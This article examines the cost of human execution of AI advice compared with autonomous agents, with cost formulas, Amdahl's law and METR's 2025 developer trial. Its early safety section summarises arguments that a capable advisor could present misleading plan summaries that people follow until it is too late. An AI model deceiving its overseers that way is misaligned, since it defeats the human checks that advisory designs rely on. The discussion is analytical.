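# The cost of having people carry out an AI advisor's recommendations

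## What it means for a person to carry out an AI's advice

In human execution, an AI system proposes actions and only a person carries them out. In autonomous execution, the AI carries out its own actions, with or without later checks by people. Human execution appeals to people who worry about what AI systems might do, mainly because the person typing the commands can refuse a bad one. The drawback is that typing the commands takes a person's time, and the job waits while they do it.

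For example, a web server may slow down because it is running out of memory. Under human execution, an engineer describes the fault to the AI, which proposes a command to list the programs using the most memory. The engineer logs in, runs the command and pastes the output back. The AI then names a likely cause and proposes a restart. The engineer restarts the service, watches the memory graph for a while and reports what happened. If the memory fills up again, they repeat the process. Under autonomous execution, the AI runs the first command, reads the output, restarts the service, checks the memory graph and records what it did. The diagnosis and repair may be identical, but human execution requires an engineer at each step, and the server stays slow while the next step waits for the engineer.

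### Advisors and agents

The standard way of drawing this line comes from Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was criticizing a charity that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. He described two kinds of program that both calculate which action would maximize some parameter, given the data they have. A "tool" then displays the result, including the action's likely intermediate effects and the alternatives that also scored well, while an "agent" executes the action. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one, and the user does the driving. Karnofsky argued that if a programmer can separate the calculation from the execution, the programmer can make the program display the result instead of acting on it. He thought this was possible for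 most or all modern software.

An advisor is an AI that proposes actions but cannot perform them. An agent performs actions itself, sees the results and continues. Seeing the results goes a little beyond Karnofsky's two steps, but it matters a lot for cost. An agent repairing a server runs a command, reads the output and uses it to choose the next command, possibly many times in one job. If an advisor is doing the repair instead, a person has to run each command and report the output back.

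How much the person has to do depends on what the advisor is allowed to look at. The engineer has to copy and paste the server's logs unless the advisor has permission to read them. Karnofsky's tool takes its data as fixed, though he allowed that it might have a predetermined set of simple, safe ways to collect more.

In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a related idea, the "oracle", which is an AI that only answers questions (summarized for a reading group in Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 15*, 2014). *Thinking inside the box* (2012), an earlier paper by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, gives nearly the same definition. Bostrom contrasts the oracle with a "genie", which carries out a command and then waits for another, and a "sovereign", which acts in the world on its own, possibly toward long-term goals.

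An oracle in Bostrom's sense may well have goals, which it can pursue only through its answers. Karnofsky insisted that his tool has no goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky's response to him, *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, nevertheless classed the tool as a "non-self-modifying planning" oracle. The disagreement matters more for safety than for the cost of human execution, which it hardly affects because a person carries out the advice of either system.

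### Why accept a slower system

The safety argument for having people carry out an AI's advice is that a mistaken or malicious plan has no effect until someone acts on it, and that person can stop at any point. Karnofsky thought that even a very capable general AI would be "far more safe" as a tool than as an agent.

Part of his case, though, depended on the tool having no reason to mislead anyone. Having a person carry out the advice doesn't by itself ensure this, because it removes the system's means of acting but doesn't change what the system optimizes for.

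Stuart Armstrong argued in *Tools versus agents* (2012) that a person choosing among an advisor's plans sees a summary of each plan, and so depends on the summary being honest and complete. An efficient plan for an ambitious goal would probably read as a list of innocuous steps (run this algorithm, fund that laboratory, write to this politician), and the reader would have to trust the AI's account of where they lead. Armstrong saw one advantage in human execution. A plan that opens with visible harm would fail, because people would notice after the first step or two and refuse to go on. But he argued that a sufficiently capable advisor would produce only plans that people never want to stop, or don't want to stop until it is too late. He concluded that the tool was "slightly safer than a free agent AI, but not by much".

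Armstrong was assuming a superintelligent system. The argument is weaker when an AI advises an engineer on running a server, but it still applies. The engineer can refuse a command to delete the customer database, but may not notice a harmful instruction in forty lines of unfamiliar configuration.

Habit weakens the protection further. Gwern Branwen warns in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that the more people use and trust such a system, the less they check its answers before acting on them. Armstrong argued in *Tools want to become agents* (2014) that people who always follow an AI's advice indirectly turn it into an agent. Someone who carries out every recommendation without checking it has all the disadvantages of human execution but gets little of the safety.

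### Four arrangements

Human execution and fully unwatched autonomy have two common arrangements between them. From most human involvement to least:

1. The person executes everything. The AI proposes a restart, and the engineer performs it and reports back.
2. The person approves and the machine executes. The AI proposes a restart, the engineer agrees, and the AI performs it.
3. The machine executes and the person checks afterwards. The AI restarts the server, and the engineer reads the record later and undoes the change if it was wrong.
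4. Nobody checks. The AI restarts the server, and no person looks at the record unless something visibly breaks.

Autonomous execution covers every case in which the AI acts without prior approval, whether or not anyone checks later.

A single product can span most of this range. Microsoft's Azure SRE (site reliability engineering) Agent diagnoses and repairs faults in cloud services. *Create and use an Azure SRE Agent (preview)* describes a read-only mode in the preview version, in which the agent inspects applications and recommends repairs for a person to make. Microsoft's *Run Modes* illustrates two other modes with almost the same server job as above. In Review mode, the agent reports that a service is slow because of high memory usage, proposes a restart, warns of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime and shows Approve and Deny buttons. In Autonomous mode, it restarts the service and reports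 that memory usage is back to normal. Autonomous mode amounts to checking afterwards if someone reads the report, and otherwise to no checking at all.

Real deployments also mix the arrangements within one job. The approval buttons in Review mode cover only operations on Azure infrastructure, so emails and chat messages go out without approval unless the customer adds rules to hold them back.

The settings also change. In March 2026, the product's incident response plans, which govern how it reacts to a fault, required approval by default. By June, Microsoft had made Autonomous the default, while still recommending Review for incidents on production systems, the ones that customers depend on. The change shows how small the step is from approving actions to not approving them, but a default is weak evidence of what customers choose and no evidence of what either mode costs them.

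Researchers have drawn finer scales than this one. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for remotely controlling undersea vehicles. Feng and colleagues' *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) names five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Even at the operator level, the lowest, the agent acts on the user's commands. Full human execution therefore falls below this scale, and findings about agents at the lowest level of autonomy don't cover it.

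The phrase "human-in-the-loop" is also ambiguous. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) notes that people use it both for systems in which a person decides with an AI's help and for systems in which the AI decides and acts while people handle exceptions. The paper proposes calling the first kind "AI-in-the-loop". Readers need to know whether the human performs the actions or only permits them before they can interpret a claim about the cost of a human in the loop.

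### Approving and performing

To approve a restart, an engineer reads the AI's proposal, judges it and clicks a button. To perform the restart, the engineer also reads and judges the proposal, but then logs in, finds the right service, runs the command, waits for it to finish and tells the AI what happened. The cost at issue here is the work of these additional steps.

Carrying out an idea by hand can take much more of a person's time than approving it and letting an AI system execute it. *Auto-RecSys* (2026) describes an AI system that runs experiments on industrial recommender systems, the software that picks which items to show a user. Its developers report that taking one idea through the manual process requires hours to days of active human work on implementation, validation, submission, monitoring, recovery from failures and analysis. When a researcher only chooses the idea and reviews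 the implementation, and the system does the rest, they report that the hands-on time falls to minutes and that the attention one idea used to take now covers more than a dozen.

These figures come from the system's own builders. The manual process also includes writing the implementation, which an advisor could draft for the researcher, so the gap between hours and minutes probably overstates the time added by having a person carry out the advice. It does seem to take longer when a person does it, but we need better evidence of how much longer.

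Approval also takes people's time, and how much depends on how often the system stops to ask. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) states in its design rationale that "exhaustive step-by-step oversight" wipes out the efficiency gains of automation.

*AutoResearchClaw* automates scientific research from literature screening to the written paper, and it offers seven modes, from full automation to explicit approval at every stage. Its developers favor asking for approval only at a small number of important decisions, because they found that full automation lowers quality where expert judgment matters. The system asks less often at stages where the researcher nearly always approves. Microsoft similarly advises customers to start in Review mode, watch for two to four weeks, and then switch to Autonomous mode for whatever they always approve. But a person can approve every recommendation either because the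 AI was right each time or because they weren't reading, and Feng and colleagues list "meaningless approvals" among the open problems of the approver role.

### The objections to advice-only AI, and the costs to estimate

One of Branwen's two objections to keeping AI systems in an advisory role is economic: people are slow and expensive, and as the AI's part of a job gets faster, the person's part takes up a growing share of the total time (an instance of Amdahl's law). He imagines a trading algorithm whose human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, so that faster software can at most double the overall speed. The half is an assumption, and high-frequency trading is close to the best case for his argument, because a trade can't wait ten minutes for a person, while fixing a slow server usually can. He adds that people introduce mistakes of their own. In "advanced chess",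 where people play with computer help, the human partner at first improved on the program's play, but from around 2007 human errors, even misclicks, increasingly decided games.

His other objection is that a system that acts can choose what data to gather, test its guesses and learn from the results, and so become better even at giving advice. He cites the Go program AlphaGo, which trained first on records of human games and reached superhuman strength only by playing against itself.

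For an advisor of a given ability, having a person carry out its recommendations has three costs to estimate. The most obvious is working time, or attention time, which is the minutes a person spends working on the job, including reading, typing and reporting back.

Delay is separate from the time a person spends on a job, because a job that needs two minutes of an engineer's attention can still sit untouched overnight. Latency is the time between a recommendation and its execution. Each step that needs a person adds its own latency to the elapsed time, which runs from the start of the job to its end. In notes on oversight, Grace explains that the delay depends on how often a person is involved. Checking in with an AI once a day slows it little if it works alone the rest of the time, while involving a person in every internal decision could make it very slow.

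Errors are harder to count, because a person both adds and removes them. An engineer who follows sound advice but restarts the wrong server makes an execution error. An advice error is a damaging mistake in what the AI proposed, such as a command that would wipe a server, and the engineer can stop it by refusing to run the command. The catch rate is the share of advice errors that people stop before acting on them. If it is high enough, people prevent more damage than they cause, and the error cost of human execution is negative.

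## Writing down the cost: working time, delay and errors

Estimating the working time, delay and errors for a particular job starts with listing its steps. A step is one action that the AI proposes and a person performs. Each step has three times to write down: how long the AI takes to propose the action, how long the proposal waits before a person starts on it, and how long the person spends reading it, performing it and reporting back. For the engineer with the slow server, these might be one minute for the AI to suggest a command, five minutes before the engineer looks at the screen, and four minutes to run the command and paste in the output.

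Under autonomous execution, the times to record are how long the agent takes over each step and how long a person spends on the whole job. The person's time is easy to underestimate. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, divides the human effort in AI-assisted work into specifying what is wanted, breaking the task into pieces the AI can handle, checking the output and correcting mistakes. An agent still needs a person to do some of each.

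*Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of the economic value AI systems produce per unit of energy, has sensible rules for keeping such records. An expert who works with AI records the time spent on setup, prompting, monitoring, review and correction, plus any time spent waiting for the AI's output. For an AI system working alone, the recorded time includes everything until the system stops, even in runs that time out or produce inferior work. When people are carrying out an AI's recommendations, it's better to log the waiting separately, since they may be doing something useful in the meantime.

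### The formulas

Suppose a job has $n$ steps. For step $i$, let $p_i$ be the AI's time to propose the action, $w_i$ the wait until the person starts, and $h_i$ the person's working time. Under human execution:

$$\text{attention time} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i$$

$$\text{elapsed time} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (p_i + w_i + h_i)$$

For an agent, let $a_i$ be the time it takes to choose and perform step $i$, $c$ the time a person spends checking the finished job, and $w_c$ the wait before that check begins. Under autonomous execution:

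$$\text{attention time} = c$$

$$\text{elapsed time} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i + w_c + c$$

These formulas leave out the time the person spends describing the job at the start, which should be similar under both arrangements.

The total cost of a job under either arrangement is then

$$\text{total cost} = v \times \text{attention time} + d \times \text{elapsed time} + L + M$$

where $v$ is the value of a minute of the person's time, $d$ is the cost of a minute's delay, $L$ is the expected loss from errors and $M$ is the bill for running the AI. A minute of the person's work appears in both of the first two terms. This isn't double counting, because that minute uses up the person's time and also holds up the job.

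The expected loss, $L$, is the chance of each kind of damaging error multiplied by the loss it causes, added up over all kinds. If one job in 100 goes wrong and takes 500 minutes to put right, $L$ is five minutes per job. $L$ includes both execution errors and advice errors that nobody catches.

Leaving $L$ out would make every minute of human involvement look like waste. *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) discusses the complaint that a human in the loop becomes a bottleneck. It accepts this for some time-critical uses, but argues that in many complex tasks a slight delay is worth it if human input raises the success rate enough. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, gives an example of this trade-off in which a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra defects per 100 tasks. The tool is worth using only if a defect takes less than 600 minutes to deal with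 (18 / 0.03 = 600).

### A job with 20 steps

For example, a job might have 20 steps like the server step above. The AI needs one minute to propose each action, and the person starts five minutes later and works for four minutes. An agent takes one and a half minutes per step to do the same job, and as soon as it finishes, a person spends 40 minutes checking the result. These numbers are invented but easy to replace with measured ones.

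| | Human execution | Autonomous execution | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's time | 20 × 1 = 20 min | 20 × 1.5 = 30 min | |
| Waiting for the person | 20 × 5 = 100 min | 0 min | |
| Attention time | 20 × 4 = 80 min | 40 min | 2.0 |
| Elapsed time | 200 min | 70 min | 2.9 |

Autonomous execution halves the person's work and finishes the job 2.9 times as fast. The reduction in work matters more to someone with a long backlog of routine jobs, because it determines how many they can finish in a week, while the speed matters more if customers can't use the server until the job is finished. Before counting errors and the AI's bill, having a person carry out the AI's recommendations costs between 2 and 2.9 times as much as autonomous execution, whatever prices one puts on attention and delay.

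The ratios change somewhat when the example includes time it left out. If describing the job takes ten minutes under either arrangement, attention time becomes 90 minutes against 50, a ratio of 1.8. If the final check also has to wait five minutes for the person, the agent's job takes 75 minutes and the ratio of elapsed times is 2.7.

The elapsed ratio depends even more on how long the actions take. Liang's model covers only thinking and deciding, and he points out that clinical trials or deliveries take just as long however capable the AI is. Suppose each of the 20 steps starts a process that runs unattended for ten minutes, whoever started it. Elapsed time rises to 400 minutes under human execution and 270 under autonomous execution, so the ratio falls to about 1.5. The attention ratio is still 2 because the person's work hasn't changed. So an agent's advantage in elapsed time can be larger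 or smaller than its advantage in attention time.

### How many jobs one person can finish

Under human execution, each job takes 80 minutes of attention, so a person can finish 0.75 jobs per hour. With the agent, each job takes 40 minutes of attention, so they can finish 1.5. These figures assume that the person fills every gap in one job with work on another. A person who waits during the gaps instead finishes one job every 200 minutes under human execution, or 0.3 per hour, and one every 70 minutes with the agent, or about 0.86 per hour. Throughput then rises by a factor of 2.9 instead of 2. Most people are probably in between, since a five-minute gap is long enough to answer an email but hardly long enough to start on another server.

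Research on controlling robots has a measure for this called fan-out, which Olsen and Goodrich proposed in 2003. It estimates how many robots one operator can run at once. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) gives the formula as

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{neglect time} + \text{interaction time}}{\text{interaction time}}$$

Neglect time is how long the operator can ignore a robot before its performance drops too far, and interaction time is how long the operator takes to deal with the robot.

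The formula also applies to the 20-step job if neglect time is the gap between one piece of the person's work and the next. Under human execution, the gap is six minutes and each piece of work takes four, so one person can keep (6 + 4) / 4 = 2.5 jobs going. With the agent, the gap is 30 minutes and the work takes 40, so one person can keep (30 + 40) / 40 = 1.75 jobs going. The person handles fewer jobs at once with the agent but finishes twice as many per hour, because each job ends much sooner. How many systems someone supervises at once is therefore a poor measure of how much they get done. The figures of 2.5 and 1.75 are best cases, because some jobs have to queue when several need the same person at the same moment.

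Adding people can also reduce elapsed time without reducing the total work. In Liang's model of organizations whose members all use AI agents, the elapsed time for a large task can grow as slowly as the square root of its size, while total human effort grows in direct proportion to its size. A task four times as large could take only twice as long but would need four times as much human work.

### Amdahl's law

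It's tempting to think that a fast enough advisor would make up for the slowness of the person. How much a faster advisor can help follows from a simple calculation. Suppose a job takes time $T$, and a fraction $f$ of that time goes on a part that someone makes $s$ times faster. The rest still takes $(1-f)T$, and the improved part now takes $fT/s$. Dividing the old time by the new one gives the speed-up:

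$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{T}{(1-f)T + fT/s} = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

However large $s$ becomes, the speed-up can't exceed $1/(1-f)$. This is Amdahl's law.

Amdahl (1967) made the argument without equations, against the fashion for building computers from many parallel processors. He observed that about 40 percent of the instructions computers executed were for managing data, and that this work seemed to have to be done in sequence. He thought designers might halve it in a specialized machine but were very unlikely to cut it to a third. This sequential work would therefore limit a parallel machine to five to seven times the speed of a sequential one, however many processors it had.

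In the 20-step job, the advisor's proposals take 20 of the 200 minutes, so $f$ is 0.1. Doubling the advisor's speed saves 10 minutes. An infinitely fast advisor saves 20, and the job still takes 180 minutes, a speed-up of 1.11. If the person fills the gaps with other jobs, even this speed-up doesn't raise their throughput, because each job still takes 80 minutes of their work.

Eliminating the wait would shorten the job more than any increase in the advisor's speed could. If the person started on every proposal immediately, the job would take 100 minutes.

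In the trading example from *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, $f$ is 0.5, which gives the limit of 2. Just before that example, Branwen writes that if a step takes 10 percent of the time, eliminating it raises output by "no more than 10%". The correct limit is 11.1 percent, because cutting the time per job by 10 percent lets a system finish 100 jobs in the time it used to need for 90. The error matters little at 10 percent but grows with the step's share of the time. Removing a step that takes half the time raises output by 100 percent, which Branwen gets right in the trading example.

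The 20-step job also shows how quickly the person's share of the time grows as the AI improves. The person's work and the wait for it take nine minutes per step, or 180 minutes in total, however fast the advisor is. The last column of the table is based on the assumptions that an agent would need no more time per step than the advisor and that nobody would check its work.

| Advisor's time per step | Whole job | Share due to the person | Largest speed-up from removing the person |
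|---|---|---|---|
| 9 min | 360 min | 50% | 2 |
| 1 min | 200 min | 90% | 10 |
| 6 sec | 182 min | 99% | 91 |

Human execution at most doubles the time a job takes when the advisor is slow, but it accounts for almost all of the elapsed time when the advisor is very fast. As models get faster, the job therefore takes a larger multiple of the time the AI would need alone, even though the person is no slower than before.

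An agent whose work someone checks cannot come close to the figures in the last column, because Amdahl's law applies to agents too. In the original example, the check takes 40 of the agent's 70 minutes. Even an infinitely fast agent would only bring the job down to 40 minutes, which is five times as fast as human execution with a one-minute advisor.

Real systems tend to speed up less than Amdahl's law allows, so an estimate from the formula is best read as an upper limit. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) reports that as teams of language models grew, their speed-ups stayed well below Amdahl's bound, even on highly parallel work.

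### Longer jobs and failed runs

The 40-minute check is the most important number on the agent's side of the example, but it isn't clear how it should change with the length of the job. Liang assumes that checking time grows in proportion to the output, so a 40-step job would need 80 minutes of checking and the agent would still halve the person's work. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, assume that a person checks only the last of a series of AI steps, and that this takes the same time however many steps came before. A 40-step job would then need 40 minutes of the person's attention, a quarter of the 160 minutes needed if the person carried out the steps.

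Each assumption seems right for some work. Reading every line of a change takes longer when the change is longer, but running a test on the finished result may not. Liang names automated testing as a case where his assumption fails.

A longer run also has more chances to fail. In the model of Demirer and colleagues, a run succeeds only if every step does, and the person repeats the whole run until it works. If each of $n$ steps succeeds with probability $q$, the expected attention time is the time for one check divided by $q^n$. A person who carries out the steps sees each result as it comes and repeats only the step that failed, so the divisor is $q$ instead of $q^n$.

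Their formula gives the following for the 20-step job:

| Success rate per step | Attention, human execution | Attention, agent | Elapsed, human execution | Elapsed, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80 min | 40 min | 200 min | 70 min |
| 99% | 81 min | 49 min | 202 min | 86 min |
| 95% | 84 min | 112 min | 211 min | 195 min |

If the agent gets 95 percent of steps right, it takes up more of the person's working time than doing the steps themselves would, although the work still finishes slightly sooner. The agent saves the person working time only if it gets more than about 96.4 percent of steps right.

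This model is too pessimistic about agents. An agent sees the results of its actions and can often repair a failed step during the run, and a person who finds one bad step rarely throws away the other 19. Splitting the run also reduces the expected attention time. With a success rate of 95 percent and a 20-minute check after every ten steps, it falls from 112 minutes to 67. But the model assumes, optimistically, that the check finds every failure.

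Demirer and colleagues also show that judging each step separately can lead to the wrong choice of which steps to hand over. In one of their examples, the AI succeeds at the middle of three steps only 30 percent of the time, and that step would take less human time if a person did it. If each step is done in whichever way takes less human time, the job takes 35.4 units of it. Letting the AI run all three steps and checking once at the end takes 15.6, even with the repeated attempts, because the person avoids a time-consuming first step that the AI nearly always gets right. An estimate therefore has to compare ways of doing the whole job.

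### Misleading comparisons

Many published figures on AI and productivity compare people who use an AI with people who don't. Lijo cites an experiment in which developers with the Copilot assistant finished a programming task in 56 percent less time than developers without it. A figure like this shows that an advisor is useful, but the cost of human execution is the difference between the advisor and an agent. Suppose the 20-step job takes an engineer 160 minutes without AI, 80 with the advisor and 40 with the agent. The advisor saves 80 minutes per job, but the cost of human execution is the 40 minutes more that the engineer spends than with the agent.

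Another mistake is to count proposals instead of finished jobs. The advisor in the example can produce 60 proposals an hour, and the person can carry out 15. A model twice as fast could produce 120, but the person would still finish three jobs every four hours.

People also leave out the final check. Without it, the agent in the example takes 30 minutes, needs no human attention, and looks 6.7 times as fast as human execution. Lijo illustrates this with two analysts who each get an AI draft of a brief that takes 90 minutes to write by hand. One checks the draft against the sources, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft, doesn't check it, and finishes in six minutes with both wrong figures still in it.

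The same omission can change a reported speed-up by a factor of almost 100. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) describes OpenAI's test of AI models on realistic work from 44 occupations. OpenAI's announcement, which Lijo quotes, said the models were roughly 100 times as fast as experts. That figure compares only working time. An expert needs 404 minutes per task on average, and GPT-5 needs about 4.5. But an expert also needs about 109 minutes to review the model's work, and graders rated it better than the expert's only 39 percent of the time. If the expert redoes the other 61 percent from scratch, the average task takes 4.5 + 109 + 246 minutes, or about 360, which is a speed-up of 1.12. The paper's estimate rises to 1.39 if the expert lets the model try repeatedly before redoing the work.

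The assumption that the expert redoes every rejected draft from scratch is pessimistic, since many drafts would need only small repairs. Lijo calculates that if repairs took no time, the speed-up would be about 3.6. A model that produced drafts instantly would raise it only to 3.7, because the review alone takes 27 percent of the time the expert would need to do the task.

Counting a check against the agent would also be unfair if the job needs that check anyway. The 20-step example has no final check under human execution because the person has already seen every result. If a company has someone spend 40 minutes reviewing every finished job, whoever did it, human execution takes 120 minutes of attention and 240 minutes of elapsed time. The agent's advantage then grows to a factor of 3 in attention time and 3.4 in elapsed time.

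## Measuring working time: METR's trials with software developers

The 20-step example used invented times. Some of the most careful attempts to measure how long people take when they work with an AI come from software development.

Peng and colleagues' 2023 test of GitHub Copilot, a well-known early experiment, found the 56 percent time saving that Lijo cites. The developers wrote a very basic web server in JavaScript that had to pass automatic tests. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, object that most software work is nothing like this, and that the AI had probably seen plenty of similar code in training. They also object to experiments that use real work but measure output by counting lines of code or finished changes. An AI can raise both counts without anyone getting more done, by writing longer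 code or by leading people to divide the same work into smaller pieces.

Becker and Rush work at METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), which studies what AI systems can do. Their trial measured how long experienced developers took to finish real tasks with and without AI.

### How the 2025 trial worked

METR recruited 16 developers who regularly contribute to open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The developers knew these projects very well, having worked on them for five years and made 1,500 contributions on average. The projects averaged over a million lines of code and had strict quality standards.

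Each developer listed real tasks that their project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and split up the larger ones so that most would take two hours or less. They also forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. METR then used a simulated coin flip for each task to decide whether the developer could use AI on it. Because the list was already fixed, AI use could not affect the result by changing which tasks developers chose or how they divided them.

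The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the strongest models available at the time. METR gave the developers a short training session in Cursor and paid them $150 an hour.

The developers reported how long they worked on each task, including time spent on changes a reviewer later asked for. METR told them to count only active time, not time spent waiting for a reviewer. The trial therefore measured something close to attention time and gives little information about elapsed time. It also left out the time reviewers spent.

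To estimate the effect of AI, METR fitted the following equation to the results:

$$\log T_i = \alpha + \beta\,\text{AI}_i + \delta \log \hat{T}_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $T_i$ is the time task $i$ took, $\text{AI}_i$ is 1 if METR allowed AI on it and 0 otherwise, $\hat{T}_i$ is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever the other terms don't explain. The percentage change in working time is $e^{\beta} - 1$. Logarithms make the effect proportional, so a few very long tasks don't dominate the estimate.

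The equation includes the forecast because it is a good guide to how hard a task is. By chance, the tasks with AI allowed were slightly harder, with an average forecast of 116 minutes without AI, against 106 for the others. Simply comparing average times would give an estimate that AI increased working time by 34 percent. Adjusting for the forecasts lowers that estimate to 19 percent.

### Slower, but feeling faster

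Tasks took 19 percent longer when the developers were allowed to use AI. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 2 to 39 percent longer, so the trial is fairly good evidence that AI slowed these developers down, but the size of the slowdown is very uncertain.

The developers had expected the opposite, forecasting before the coin flips that AI would cut their time by 24 percent. After finishing all their tasks, they still thought it had cut their time by 20 percent. Outside experts' forecasts were further off. Economists predicted a 39 percent cut, and machine learning researchers predicted 38 percent.

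Becker and colleagues still found a slowdown when they changed their measurements and assumptions. It was 25 percent when they measured time by the length of the screen recordings, compared with 24 percent from the developers' own reports on the same tasks. It was 21 percent when they excluded developers who left assigned tasks unfinished. About 12 percent of the tasks had not gone through review when the study ended, so METR had to estimate the time for later corrections. Even extreme assumptions about those corrections gave a slowdown of between 14 and 23 percent.

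Inexperience with the tools is a more serious worry, since only 44 percent of the developers had used Cursor before. But those who had were slowed down about as much as those who hadn't, and leaving out each developer's first eight AI tasks makes little difference to the result. The paper reports a speed-up of about 25 percent for developers with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience, but that group had only one member. A second developer later told METR that he also had more than 50 hours. AI had slowed him down, and including him moves the group's estimate to roughly zero.

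The effect also varied widely between developers. AI slowed down about three quarters of them, but Quentin Anthony, one of the four who got faster, took 38 percent less time with it, according to The Decoder (2025). He credits choosing models for the jobs they are good at, starting new chats often and limiting the time he spends on them. He may be right, but each developer did so few tasks that some of the variation is probably luck.

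The developers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated reasonably well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without). They could also tell which tasks suited AI better. On the tasks where they expected the largest savings, AI didn't slow them down, and the slowdown grew as the expected saving shrank. But they misjudged AI's overall effect on their speed. So a developer who says that AI helps more with tests than with database code may well be right, while the same developer's claim to be 20 percent faster deserves much less trust.

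One possible reason for the gap is that working with AI can be more pleasant. Some participants found that it took less effort, though others noticed no difference. After the study, 69 percent kept using Cursor. If working with AI is less tiring, the value of a minute of the person's time, $v$ in the cost formula, may be lower with AI than without. A developer could reasonably accept a somewhat longer task if it were easier, but this wouldn't explain why participants thought their tasks took less time with AI.

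### Where the time went

METR also had people watch 143 hours of the developers' screen recordings and label what was happening, to within about ten seconds. After removing recordings that were broken, involved cheating or did not match the reported times, METR had 74 recordings covering 84 hours.

With AI, developers spent smaller shares of their time on writing code and on reading and searching for information. They instead spent time writing prompts, waiting for the AI (about 4 percent of their time), and reviewing and cleaning up its output (about 9 percent). The share of time with no activity on the screen also rose somewhat.

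The usable recordings average 68 minutes, so these shares come to roughly three minutes of waiting and six minutes of reviewing and cleaning up per task. Typical tasks in the trial would have involved more of both, because METR labeled the shorter recordings first.

These numbers allow a rough estimate, using Amdahl's law, of how much a faster model would have helped. Suppose a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it. Of those 119 minutes, developers spend 4.8 waiting for the model and 10.7 reviewing and cleaning up its output. A model that answered instantly would cut the task to 114.2 minutes. If its output also needed no review or correction, the task would take 103.5 minutes, still slightly longer than without AI. Prompting, idling and other changes in how developers worked apparently took at least as much time as they saved on coding and searching. The shares come from only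 44 recordings and the 19 percent slowdown is itself uncertain, but the estimate suggests that a faster model alone would not have helped these developers much.

Some of the idle time may come from developers turning to something else while they wait for the AI and returning late. The newsletter article *Is AI Slowing Us Down?* quotes Anthony as saying that people spend 30 minutes scrolling through social media while they wait for a 30-second answer. Another participant, Ruben Bloom, said that he used to look at something else while a prompt ran and carry on long after it had finished. He had just found a setting in Cursor that rings a bell when the answer is ready. The recordings can't show how common this was, but whenever a person and an AI take turns, the next step has to wait until the person comes back, which may be long after the AI is ready.

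### Why AI didn't help

METR looked at 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. It warns that the trial was too small to test them separately, so they are informed guesses.

The AI was unreliable, and the developers accepted less than 44 percent of what Cursor generated. Rejected code also took time, because they often reviewed, tested or tried to repair it before giving up. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then undid all the changes and solved it by hand. Three quarters of the developers said they read every line of the code they accepted, all said they had to modify it, and 56 percent said they often had to make major changes. The AI also seemed to do worse in large, complicated projects, where it sometimes edited unrelated parts of the code.

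Two other factors in the slowdown concern what the developers already knew. AI slowed them down more on the kinds of task they had done before, probably because experts gain less from help. They also relied on knowledge that nobody had written down, such as which odd-looking line of code must stay because old data depends on it. One developer said that an AI without this knowledge behaves like a new contributor to the project.

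The remaining explanation is overconfidence. Developers were free to stop using AI whenever it slowed them down, but people who believe a tool is saving them 20 percent of their time have no reason to stop.

METR therefore doesn't claim that AI slows down developers in general. AI might well help someone starting a small project or working in unfamiliar code, and several participants said it helped them with things they hadn't done before. One estimated that a task involving an unfamiliar feature of their version control software would have taken three hours longer without it.

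### What the trial shows about human execution

The 19 percent isn't the cost of human execution, because, like the Copilot figure, it compares working with AI to working without it.

The developers who used AI could also let it act for them. Cursor's agent mode could search the project, edit files, run commands and correct its own mistakes without constant input. The developers used it in 55 percent of the tasks with AI allowed, and Cursor's chat in 48 percent. Some also asked questions in a web browser, where the AI couldn't change the project, so they had to copy over any code they wanted. The trial's "AI allowed" condition therefore mixes work the developers carried out themselves with work the software did and the developers accepted or reverted. METR doesn't report separate times for the two.

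Participants may not have kept track of the difference. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant who works on the code of the website LessWrong tried to recall, a few months later, whether they had been using agents at all at the start.

The screen recordings can't separate the two either. The labels cover writing a prompt, waiting for an answer, reading it and cleaning up the code, as well as running tests, compiling and saving changes. But no label distinguishes a test that the developer ran because the AI suggested it from one they would have run anyway. The work that human execution adds is spread across categories that appear in all programming.

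The trial does measure the time people spend explaining the task to an AI, waiting, reading the result and repairing it. Most of this work remains when the AI can edit the files itself, and for these developers even such a tool took more time than it saved. This fits the earlier calculation, in which an agent that gets too many steps wrong takes up more of a person's time than doing the steps without it would.

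Agents may still save time. METR mentions early evidence that autonomous agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet often got the main part of such tasks right, though they left out things like tests and documentation. To estimate fairly how much extra time human execution takes, researchers would need an experiment in which people do the same work with a copilot and with an agent.

### The follow-up

Newer models soon surpassed those used in the 2025 trial. The LessWrong developer, who took part in February 2025, wrote that models had since become strikingly more capable and needed far less guidance.

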